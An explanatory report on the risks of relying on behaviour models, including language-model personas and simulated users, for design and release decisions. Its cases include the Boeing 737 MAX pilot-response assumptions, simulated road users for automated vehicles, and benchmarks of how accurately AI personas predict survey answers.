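# Risks of relying on AI models of human behaviour in engineering and release decisions

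## How predictions about people enter design and release decisions

Anyone who designs a product has to predict what people will do with it. A warning light, for example, prevents accidents only if somebody notices it and reacts in the right way. Designers have long based such predictions on experience, laboratory tests and statistics. In the last few years they have also used language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and play roles. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argued that these systems are implicit computational models of humans, which a researcher can give money, information and preferences and then observe in an invented situation. Companies now use them in much the same way to simulate customers, patients and drivers. Real people may behave differently from the simulated ones,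 and the company may not find out until the product is in use.

In this report, a *stakeholder* is anyone who uses, operates, oversees or is affected by a system. A pedestrian, for example, is a stakeholder in other people's cars. A *behaviour model* is anything that predicts what stakeholders will do, whether it is one sentence in a requirements document or a language model playing a role. A *design decision* is a choice among possible requirements, features or safeguards. A *release decision* is the choice to put a system into use, delay it or withdraw it.

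### From a requirement to a release

When a team writes the requirements for a car's voice assistant, many of those requirements are based on assumptions about drivers, for instance that a driver who wants to avoid motorways will say so. These assumptions shape the design, because the assistant has to ask about any preferences that drivers don't volunteer.

A simulated trial can test a design choice before any driver has seen the product. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve simulated studies with industry partners, including one on a car assistant. That study paired each of 50 personas, which are descriptions of people for a language model to play, with a near-copy that had the same background and travel priorities but disclosed its preferences only when asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on the route, the assistant satisfied the personas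 that volunteered their preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often, across three language models playing the driver. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a reason to test with live drivers whether the assistant should ask about preferences first. A team under time pressure could skip that test and base a release decision on the simulated results.

A guess about how people will behave starts this chain as a sentence that somebody could delete, but by the end it is part of the product and possibly part of the test as well. A team that believes drivers speak up will tend to write simulated drivers who speak up, and the test will then confirm the belief whatever real drivers do.

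### Kinds of behaviour model

The simplest behaviour model is a written assumption, such as Boeing's expectation of how quickly 737 MAX pilots would counter a faulty flight-control command. Such an assumption takes little effort to write and anybody can read it, but it usually predicts a single response, while real people would respond in many ways.

A statistical model puts numbers on the variation. The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast how new products spread, needs only two. If F(t) is the share of people who have adopted a product by time t, the share who newly adopt it is

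f(t) = [p + q·F(t)] · [1 − F(t)],

where p stands for outside influence such as advertising and q for word of mouth. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% of people adopt at the start. Once 30% have the product, the rate is (0.01 + 0.045) × 0.7, or just under 4% per period. The same idea works person by person: a simulated individual adopts with a small fixed probability, or with a probability that grows with the share of neighbours who already have.

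Personas replace the numbers with a description in words. The language model is told that it is, say, a rural patient with little money and a long journey to the clinic, and it answers a questionnaire accordingly. A simulated user goes further by operating the product or talking to it over many steps. In another case from Zhu and colleagues, simulated users visited the website of a professional network. About 98% reached the sign-up entrance, but only about 1% said they would register, and the reasons they gave concerned identity checks and how their documents would be handled. They generally rated the site as clear, so if real visitors feel the same, a team that had asked only about clarity would have improved the wrong thing.

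The last kind of prediction starts from logs of real use, which a team runs against the new version. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, SimGym, that replays traces of real shop traffic through software agents that operate a browser. Replay relies least on invented behaviour, but it needs detailed logs, and it is still a prediction because the people in the logs were reacting to the old design.

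Making a model more complex does not guarantee more *fidelity*, which is how closely simulated behaviour matches that of the real people it represents. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, worked through what it would take to rebuild the Bass model with language-model characters, such as a gadget enthusiast and a traditionalist. Each step of the Bass model often represents a year, so a conversation lasting minutes has to stand for a year of changing opinions. The modeller then has to keep the characters on topic, cut their talk short and give them a memory, and each fix restores some of the scripting that the characters were supposed to make unnecessary. An engineer can trace a strange forecast from a two-parameter model to the parameter that caused it, but finding the cause is much harder with a hundred chatting characters.

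### When an error changes the decision

Write V(d) for the true value of a design d: its average outcome over what people really do. If P(y | d) is the probability that a person faced with design d behaves in way y, and u(d, y) measures how good the result is, then

V(d) = Σ P(y | d) · u(d, y),

with the sum running over all behaviours y. Before release nobody knows P. The predicted value V̂(d) uses the same formula but takes its probabilities Q(y | d) from the behaviour model:

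V̂(d) = Σ Q(y | d) · u(d, y).

The error is e(d) = V̂(d) − V(d). Some error is nearly certain, but most errors do not matter to the decision.

Suppose design A is better than design B by a margin g = V(A) − V(B), and a behaviour model estimates the two values with errors e(A) and e(B). The model then predicts a margin of g + e(A) − e(B). Ties aside, a team that relies on it picks the wrong design only when e(B) − e(A) exceeds g, so an error common to both designs does not affect the choice. For example, suppose 90% of users respond correctly to warning A and 84% to warning B. A model that predicts 97% and 91% is seven points too high on both, but still ranks A first. A model that predicts 88% and 91% is only two points too low on A, but ranks B first because it is seven points too high on B.

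Release decisions often depend instead on whether V̂(d) reaches some threshold τ. Such a decision is wrong only when τ lies between the predicted and true values, and an error shared by all designs can still cause this. For example, if at least 95% of users must respond correctly, the first behaviour model, whose error did no harm in the comparison, would lead to the release of a warning that only 90% of real users heed. A simulation can therefore be accurate enough to choose between designs but not to decide whether to release the chosen one.

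Rare behaviour needs separate attention because V(d) weights each behaviour by its consequences. A behaviour model that correctly describes 999 people in 1,000 can still lead to a badly wrong estimate of V(d) if the remaining person causes serious harm.

The choice between two versions depends on the sign of the difference between them, so Benomar and colleagues at Amazon score their simulations mainly on whether they predict the right direction. They used 40 past A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different groups of live users, and their best set-up picked the right direction in 75% to 80% of them. They had first dropped tests with an ambiguous real outcome, which probably removed many of the close calls, where the difference is small enough for a modest error to flip the result.

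Building the behaviour model differently can also reverse a ranking. A business-services firm working with Zhu and colleagues wanted to know which revision of its engagement letter (the contract they sign) new clients would be more likely to accept. With persona descriptions, a version that revised both payment and liability terms beat one that revised only liability terms by 17.25 percentage points. Without them, it lost by 15.50 points. The prompts were also assembled differently in the two runs, so the missing personas may not be the whole cause. The comparison included no real clients, so it cannot show which ranking is right.

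### A language model in command of a wildfire

In *Contextualised generative AI in system of systems modelling*, Lovaco, Munjulury and Krus (2025) derived requirements for aircraft from simulated behaviour. Designers of specialised aircraft simulate missions to learn what the aircraft must be able to do. They traditionally program the people in the simulation with decision trees, which specify what to do in each situation. Lovaco and colleagues, from Linköping University and the aircraft maker Saab, used the language model GPT-4 instead of a decision tree for the incident commander, who is in charge of fighting the fire.

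One copy of GPT-4 played the commander and received operating guidelines from the firefighting literature: give complete briefings, plan how to evacuate the injured, keep radio traffic short, expect sudden shifts in the wind, and accept no unnecessary risk. Other copies received the duties of a helicopter pilot and of ground crews. The fire was simulated in NetLogo, a program for modelling many interacting agents. It burned on a grid 100 units across, with no wind, and spread once every 500 time steps. A human operator typed what had happened in the simulation into GPT-4, then adjusted the simulation to follow the commander's orders.

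In the simulation, GPT-4 acted as commander and began with a drone, one helicopter and two ground crews. It sent the helicopter to fill up at a lake near the fire and the crews to cut fire lines from the north and south. The operator then reported a second fire and a firefighter with heat stroke, and GPT-4 diverted the helicopter to evacuate the casualty. When GPT-4 was told that the other crew now had no air support and that more units were available, it moved the drone from surveillance to watching over that crew and asked for two more helicopters and three more crews. The fire eventually went out.

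Lovaco and colleagues derived four aircraft concepts from these orders. They identified the function that an episode called for and stated it as a requirement. The evacuation led to a multi-role helicopter with easy stretcher access and a water capacity of at most 1,000 litres, alongside a pure firefighting helicopter with a capacity of at least 2,000 litres. The drone's two jobs led to a fixed-wing drone able to operate for at least ten hours and a tilt-rotor drone able to hover. GPT-4 contributed the roles, but the ten-hour figure must rest on some other judgement because the simulation's time steps did not represent real lengths of time.

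Lovaco and colleagues compared GPT-4's conduct as incident commander with two firefighting pilots' answers to ten questions about how such operations run, not with a real commander's handling of the same fire. GPT-4 kept track of its units and gave coherent orders in disciplined radio form. However, it neglected wind, visibility and the size of the fire, and did not check for people on the ground before ordering water drops. It assigned the helicopter to a medical evacuation without knowing whether the crew or equipment were fit for it. During the evacuation, it neither imposed radio silence nor cleared the airspace, which one pilot had described as the key steps in such an emergency.

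Lovaco and colleagues call the outcome satisfactory for a proof of concept, but they want experts to grade the agents' decisions before anyone uses the simulation to measure performance. Expert grading would be a step towards *validation*, which means checking a behaviour model's predictions against real people in the conditions that matter. The study set its requirements before taking this step.

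The drones show what could go wrong with that order. Both pilots warned against flying drones among crewed aircraft, and one would ban drones while crewed aircraft are working. If real commanders follow that rule, a tilt-rotor drone that hovers over ground crews would be of little use during the operation, however useful it looked under GPT-4's command. The long-endurance drone might still be useful for mapping the fire at night, which the same pilot endorsed. Replacing GPT-4's behaviour Q with real commanders' behaviour P could therefore change which drone is worth building, but the study has no data to show whether it would.

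### The case for simulated people

The aircraft designers seem to have had no alternative at so early a stage, since nobody is allowed to set a forest on fire to see how a commander reacts. When the hazard rules out a trial with real people, the choice is between some behaviour model and none, and a language model that improvises may produce situations that whoever wrote a decision tree did not think of. The argument also applies, less strongly, to ordinary business. The firm with the engagement letter did not want to test unproven contract terms on clients it might lose.

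Cost and speed matter more often. A live A/B test takes engineering work, enough user traffic and typically weeks of measurement, as Benomar and colleagues point out, which limits how many ideas a company can try. Simulated people also reach groups that are expensive to recruit. Zhu and colleagues questioned 900 personas across nine combinations of region and age in India about access to health care, and had 200 personas in each of four specialist roles, among them oncology pharmacists and molecular pathologists, review one patient record. They could also build pairs that differ in a single trait, as with the drivers. In a real population income, age, health and education come tangled together, and no recruiter can supply two patients who are identical except for their income. (Whether the altered persona behaves as such a patient would is a separate matter.)

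The economist John Horton, lead author of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, makes perhaps the best argument for simulation. In Stackpole's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, which MIT Sloan published in September 2026, he compares it to a dress rehearsal for expensive research. A company may build and test three or four variants of a product but never 700,000, and most companies gather no informal evidence at this stage, so even a rough behaviour model may improve on a hunch. Horton has an interest here, since he co-founded Expected Parrot, a platform for research with digital personas, and advises Anthropic. His argument still holds as long as the real research follows, but it is much weaker when the simulation is the last test before release. The article suggests that Anthropic could have simulated developers' reactions before a Claude Code pricing experiment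 that it had to reverse after a backlash, but it cites no simulation that predicted the backlash.

### How widely companies use them in 2026

Interest in simulated users exceeds their measured use. The company User Interviews surveyed 150 user researchers in May 2026 for *The State of Synthetic Users*. Asked where simulated users are valuable, 46% named the design of surveys and screening questions, 34% usability testing and 32% early-stage research, while 21% saw no appropriate use. These opinions about usefulness are weak evidence of practice. User Interviews also sells access to human participants and found many of its respondents through its own newsletter and contacts. Development Corporate, a consultancy that recomputed the published data, reports that 97% of the same researchers had used AI tools in their work and describes their adoption of synthetic users as near zero.

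Greenbook's *GRIT 2026 Insights Practice Report* (2026) lists synthetic data and personas among the major themes that market research professionals follow, which they were not in 2025. Only 14% of client-side researchers and 5% of analysts named the theme. Suppliers are promoting these tools more actively. Ipsos markets synthetic data for testing concepts and products, and YouGov (2026) advertises digital twins of real people. Together with the Amazon work and the twelve partner studies, this shows that some large companies build and try such tools. None of these surveys counts how many release decisions have relied on simulated people. Nearly 63% of the researchers surveyed by User Interviews said their teams had no guidance on using simulated users.

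## Assumed pilots and simulated road users in safety approval

Regulators relied on predictions of human behaviour to approve aircraft long before language models were used to simulate customers. The Boeing 737 MAX shows in unusual detail how such a prediction can fail. Two of these passenger jets crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing, not an AI model, had predicted that pilots would recognise a certain fault at once and correct it, and that assumption helped determine how many safeguards the aircraft needed.

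### How an assumption about pilots set the safeguards

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this kind of adjustment *trim*. MCAS acted only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and it read the angle from one sensor at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later.

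A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Boeing had to give this failure a *hazard classification*, a severity grade that sets how strict the safeguards must be. The grades run from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and Boeing chose "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later examined that choice. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that "major" meant the failure had a remote probability and might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. A "hazardous" grade would have required Boeing to trace systematically which single faults could cause the failure, and would generally have meant taking readings from two sensors.

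The grade depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column and follow memorised emergency procedures. The relevant procedure, for a "runaway stabiliser", includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing concluded that pilots could react within four seconds, which was one reason for the "major" grade.

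Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that the pilot would act immediately to relieve control forces. An engineer who followed it had little reason to ask whether the assumption held for this particular failure.

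### A simulator test without the alarms

Boeing put pilots in a flight simulator and made the stabiliser move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the broken sensor. It told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause.

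On a real aircraft, the broken sensor that sets off MCAS also activates the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and produces messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The simulator pilots received none of these warnings. In the notation used earlier for behaviour models, Boeing's test could estimate P(y | trim movement), the probability of each response when the trim moves and nothing else is wrong. The safety of the aircraft depended on P(y | trim movement and alarms), which Boeing had not measured.

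The trials also covered unintended stabiliser movements of only up to 0.6 degrees, the original limit, while the final version of MCAS could command 2.5 degrees at low speed. After revising MCAS in March 2016, Boeing had pilots evaluate it again in the simulator and left the grade unchanged, but it never tested repeated activations or an unintended movement of the full 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* quotes a Boeing presentation from December 2018 in which the company said it had judged repeated activation "no worse than" a single one. That is true if the pilots fully undo each movement before the next begins, but any part they don't undo accumulates.

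Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found references to this event in at least six internal documents written between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing found no record of telling the FAA. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme told the committee he had learned of the result only in 2020.

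A single slow response counts against a design that needs every trained crew to react in time, even though it cannot show how quickly pilots react on average. Test pilots probably react faster than typical crews. In a small study reported by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2023, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed.

### What the pilots did on three flights

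The fault first occurred in service on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered this and several further movements, and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening. The captain then used the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return and switched the motor off for the rest of the flight. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the crew was also lucky, because a third pilot travelling in the spare cockpit seat saw what was wrong and told them what to do.

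The captain reported the disagreeing instruments to the maintenance staff but did not mention the cutout switches. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610, with the same faulty reading. MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept countering it while the first officer searched for a checklist and asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. Near the end the captain handed over the controls, and the first officer trimmed back too little each time. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. All 189 people on board died.

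On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it described the symptoms and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa four months later, on 10 March 2019, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain only partly countered the first nose-down movement. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling hard to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two short electric trim inputs, which implies that somebody had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

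Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the problem, fully re-trim the aircraft and, if necessary, use the cutout procedure. The NTSB found that the responses differed across the three flights and that none matched this expectation. On flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS movement, but he was reacting to the heavy column, and pulling did not remove the cause. Boeing's assumption was roughly right about this reflex but wrong about the diagnosis that had to follow, which the alarms made harder. One broken sensor had both activated MCAS and triggered the alarms that distracted the pilots who were supposed to stop it. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats safeguards thought to be independent.

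The "major" grade was supposed to hold for ordinary trained crews, so it was wrong if only an unusually good crew could survive the failure. Better-trained crews might have saved both flights, and the first officer on flight 610 had a training record of difficulty in handling the aircraft. Maintenance staff had also released flight 610's aircraft with a misaligned sensor. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS before the first crash.

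### The same assumption after the first crash

In December 2018, the FAA estimated the risk of letting the 737 MAX keep flying until Boeing had changed the software. It assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. Even with that assumption, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports, the FAA estimated that a fleet eventually numbering 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in about 30 years without a fix. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and did not ground the aircraft.

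In this kind of calculation, the predicted number of crashes is proportional to the share of pilots who fail. If five in 100 failed instead of one, the prediction would rise from 15 crashes to 75. The assumed 99% success rate therefore mattered as much as any engineering estimate of how often sensors break.

The three flights make the 99% figure very hard to believe. If each crew had an independent 1% chance of losing the aircraft, the probability of at least two losses in three flights would be about 3 in 10,000. The flights do not give a reliable failure rate either, because the crews were not a random sample and two of them flew the same aircraft. By December 2018 the FAA could have known of only two of the flights. One had ended in a crash and the other crew had needed a third pilot's help, so the evidence was already a poor basis for a figure as high as 99%.

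### What the NTSB asked for and what has changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alarms that could accompany a failure, to require the same of manufacturers of other large airliners, and to alert foreign regulators. It also asked for sound methods of testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and then for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. The last two recommendations were that the FAA develop standards for systems that help a crew see which of many alarms needs action first, and then require such systems.

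Before the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and does not activate repeatedly on a single high reading. This reduces the need to predict pilots' behaviour correctly, which is safer than trying to improve the prediction. The following month, Congress passed a law on aircraft certification. One provision requires the FAA to check that manufacturers seeking training credit for their own tests have used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions.

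Realistic response times are hard to establish. In *Human Factors Information and Processes* (2024), written for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz reviewed the research and interviewed ten of the agency's staff. In simulator studies from the early 1980s, pilots took two to three seconds to notice an alert that demanded immediate action, five to six to decide what to do, and one or two to begin doing it. The total of 8 to 11 seconds is at least twice the four seconds assumed for the "major" grade, and Boeing's slow test pilot would not have been unusual in those studies.

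Any single replacement number would also be wrong, because pilots' response times depend on the situation. In early trials of a collision-avoidance system, pilots took between one and seven seconds to act on an instruction to climb or descend. When a later version warned them of the other aircraft 40 seconds in advance, they responded in less than two seconds. Surprise slows pilots down. In a French simulator study, an automatic system levelled off an aircraft that the pilots were trying to descend, and only 7 of 16 worked out why and reduced speed, after 18 seconds on average. When the display showed the conflict, all the pilots responded appropriately, which supports the NTSB's request for clearer alarms.

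Cardosi and colleagues conclude that there is no valid method or source of data for reliably predicting pilots' behaviour in real operations, and that simulator results are a best case. They also object to the 2020 law's requirement that tests include pilots from foreign airlines, arguing that differences in language, training and culture would make the results harder to interpret. That is a fair point about statistics, but the two crews who died flew for Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. A safety test for an aircraft that will be sold around the world has to measure variation among its pilots.

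Other work is unfinished. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules under which manufacturers analyse failures, deals mainly with *latent* failures, which remain undetected until a second failure makes them dangerous. It lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of them among the seven from 2019. The accompanying guidance does tell FAA engineers to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions about new technology. This could lead someone to question a future estimate like the four-second one, but engineers would still need a tested method of predicting responses.

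In late 2024, Holder reported for an FAA advisory group in *FAA REDAC Subcommittee on Human Factors Findings and Recommendations* (2024) that existing guidance on cockpit alerts was "woefully out of date" and that a planned project to write new design standards was awaiting confirmation of funding. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from the manufacturers' association GAMA, notes that regulators call for a representative set of test pilots without giving detailed criteria for choosing one. It offers a voluntary selection procedure and treats working airline pilots as generally the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft.

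### Simulated road users

Developers of automated vehicles have to predict the behaviour of other road users as well as operators. A self-driving car's safety depends partly on how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who have had no training with it respond when it brakes or changes lane. Developers cannot stage thousands of near-collisions with members of the public, so they test the driving software in simulated traffic.

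One method is to replay recorded traffic. The software drives in place of one recorded car, and all other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. Their behaviour is realistic until the software does something the original driver did not. If it brakes two seconds earlier, for example, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The opposite error, in which a risky manoeuvre looks safe, is more dangerous. It can happen when the software pulls out in front of a car that slowed down in the recording for an unrelated reason.

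To avoid this, the simulated road users have to react. A widely used formula for car-following, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a driver's acceleration as

a = a₀ · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where a₀ is the greatest acceleration the driver would use, v the present speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the gap the driver would like. The desired gap grows with speed and with the rate at which the cars are closing. An engineer can see why such a driver brakes, and can make one more or less cautious by changing a number. But the driver never looks at a phone. A simulation full of drivers like this will tend to understate how often sudden braking leads to a rear-end collision.

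Learned agents are meant to be less mechanical. Developers train a neural network on recordings of real traffic until it can predict how each road user will move next, then use it to generate the traffic step by step. The agents react to the vehicle under test and can hesitate or cut corners, but they can also fail in ways that people don't. A slight error puts an agent in a position slightly different from any in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse, and over several seconds it may drift off the road or through another car.

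The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving company Waymo began in 2023, compares such agents on a common test. Each entrant receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score, between 0 and 1, reflects how probable the real continuation would be if those 32 versions represented what could happen. It combines measures of speed, acceleration, distance from other road users, collisions and departures from the road. Leading entries in 2025 scored about 0.785. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the recording contains only one of the many things that could have happened next, so a score of 0.785 does not mean that 78.5% of the behaviour was realistic.

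The challenge can show that one set of agents resembles recorded traffic more closely than another, but it is much less informative about emergencies because the recordings contain very few collisions. An agent can therefore score well without anyone learning how it would behave in the last second before a collision. Eight seconds of recorded traffic also cannot show how people would treat an unfamiliar vehicle after months of sharing the road with it, for example whether they would learn that it always gives way.

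### A careful driver as the standard

Regulators also use simulated people to decide how well an automated vehicle has to drive. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Guidance attached to the regulation makes "preventable" testable by describing how a competent and careful human driver performs.

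When another car cuts in, this reference driver begins to assess the risk once that car has moved 0.375 metres sideways from the centre of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes begin to act, and braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. These values come largely from Japanese research. The automated system has to avoid any collision that a driver with these reactions would have avoided.

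For example, suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h starts to move in front of it. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the reference driver brakes, and by another 3.6 metres before the cars' speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a collision. A driver who took one second longer to brake would need about 15.5 metres. If the gap is 12 metres, a collision is the system's fault when judged against the reference driver, but unavoidable when judged against the slower one.

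Boeing justified weaker safeguards by assuming that pilots would react quickly. Here, giving the reference driver fast reactions makes the test harder for the car to pass. If the simulated drivers around the car react just as quickly, however, its mistakes look less dangerous because everyone else brakes in time. Engineers therefore can't call a driver model cautious until they know whether it represents the reference driver or the surrounding traffic. A later amendment to the regulation added a second reference model, whose driver anticipates trouble and starts to brake gently before the danger is acute.

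Newer UN guidelines on automated driving allow simulation as evidence only alongside track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. A manufacturer has to show that its simulation is credible for the purpose by documenting the data and assumptions, stating the limits and uncertainties, and comparing simulated results with physical tests. UN working groups kept this approach in their drafts of a general regulation on automated driving systems.

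Comparing a simulation with physical tests works best for the vehicle itself. A track test can show whether the simulated brakes stop the car in the right distance and whether the simulated sensors detect a pedestrian in the rain. But the pedestrian on a test track is usually a dummy on a programmed path, so the test can't show whether a frightened person would have stopped, run or stepped back. A simulation can therefore pass the physical checks even if its model of the people outside the car is untested.

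### Why emergencies are the weak point

There is very little data on how pilots and road users behave in emergencies, although data on their ordinary behaviour is plentiful. Across all Boeing 737s, the stick shaker went off during or shortly after take-off only 25 times in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors. Many of those flights took place before MCAS existed, so even a complete study of them would not have shown how pilots respond to the combination that caused the crashes. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, says that cockpit designs and training across aviation rest on estimates and rules of thumb because the industry has lacked broad measurements of what crews do when something goes wrong on a commercial flight.

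More data from ordinary driving does not make up for missing data on emergencies. A thousand more hours of calm motorway driving will improve a model's account of such driving, and may raise its realism score, but will not add any examples of drivers whose brakes have failed. Trials with real people can supply some of the missing cases, but volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen and know that they will survive it, so they may not react as they would on the road.

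A behaviour model therefore has the least evidence about the rare responses that can dominate a design's value, V(d). People also vary more when they are surprised than when they are following a routine.

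## Errors in AI predictions of what people want and do

Few records exist of how people behave in real emergencies, and language models seem to offer a substitute. Their training text describes people in nearly every situation, so a model can produce a plausible reaction to a warning light or a data breach. Researchers mostly test the accuracy of such reactions against surveys and laboratory experiments, because these already provide thousands of real answers for comparison. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that the same model can look fit or unfit depending on the benchmark, and that both supporters and critics measure the errors without explaining their pattern. It therefore helps to understand how a model produces a simulated answer before looking at any scores.

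### From a description to a number

Designers used personas long before language models. *Synthetic users* (Gu, Chandrasegaran and Lloyd) describes them as storytelling tools that represent a group of users, and says a chatbot version lets designers converse with the character. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of writing a persona. The shortest lists only sex, age, education and income. The second adds an invented life, such as that of Marcus, a 34-year-old warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's soccer team. The third adds Marcus's general attitude to privacy, and the last describes how he behaves in the kind of situation being tested, for instance that he quickly accepts an app's permissions if the app seems useful. A language model writes everything after the basic list, so in the last version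 it has already supplied part of the answer that the test asks for.

The researcher then asks the persona the question. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used two kinds of prompt, one asking for the single answer the person would give and the other for the probability of each possible answer. The responses changed with details of the prompt that should not matter. On questions from a US survey, reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the single answers, while running an identical prompt twice changed only 1% to 3%.

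A third method lets the persona reply in its own words. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, asked personas how likely they were to buy a product and got back a sentence or two. Another model turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program compared this with five reference statements, one for each point on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). If γ(r) is the reply's similarity to reference statement r and γ(min) is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of rating r is, apart from a small optional constant,

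p(r) = [γ(r) − γ(min)] / Σ [γ(k) − γ(min)],

with the sum running over all five statements k. Similarities of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, for example, become probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, and an average rating of 3.9. Without the subtraction, the same similarities would give an average of about 3.2. The rating therefore depends on the researchers' arithmetic as well as on what the persona wrote.

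### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets into one test of how well language models predict how groups of people answer questions. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles and moral dilemmas, and their participants came from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model received a description of the group and predicted what share would choose each option.

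The score compares the predicted shares Q with the real shares P, using the total variation distance (TVD). This is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to turn one distribution into the other. If U is an even split across all options,

S = 100 · [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)].

Suppose 80% of people choose the first of two options. An even split is wrong by 30 percentage points and scores 0. A model that predicts 65% is wrong by 15 points and scores 50. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when real answers are evenly split.)

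On a scale where 0 is as accurate as predicting an even split and 100 is a perfect prediction, the best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even split. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer before it answered did not help. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

A prediction can be wrong about the average, or right about the average but wrong about the people who differ from it. A designer cannot tell from a score of 40 which kind of error to expect.

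### A wrong average

Maier and colleagues, from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, had data from 57 surveys, each about a different idea for a personal care product. In total, 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy the product, and the average rating was 4.0 out of 5. For each respondent, the researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a persona with the same age, income and other known characteristics.

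When asked for a number, the AI personas usually answered 3, although most real consumers had answered 4 or 5. Telling the personas to use the top of the scale more often made the spread of ratings somewhat more realistic but made the ranking of products worse. Asking for written replies worked much better, raising GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.88 on a measure of similarity that reaches 1 when two distributions are identical.

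The study's best-known result is that this method reached 90% of human test-retest reliability. To calculate it, Maier and colleagues randomly split the real respondents to each survey into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings across the 57 products. This correlation, R(human, human), shows how well one group of people predicts which products another group will prefer. They then correlated the simulated averages with those of one human half, repeated the process 2,000 times, and divided the average results:

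ρ = average R(human, simulated) / average R(human, human).

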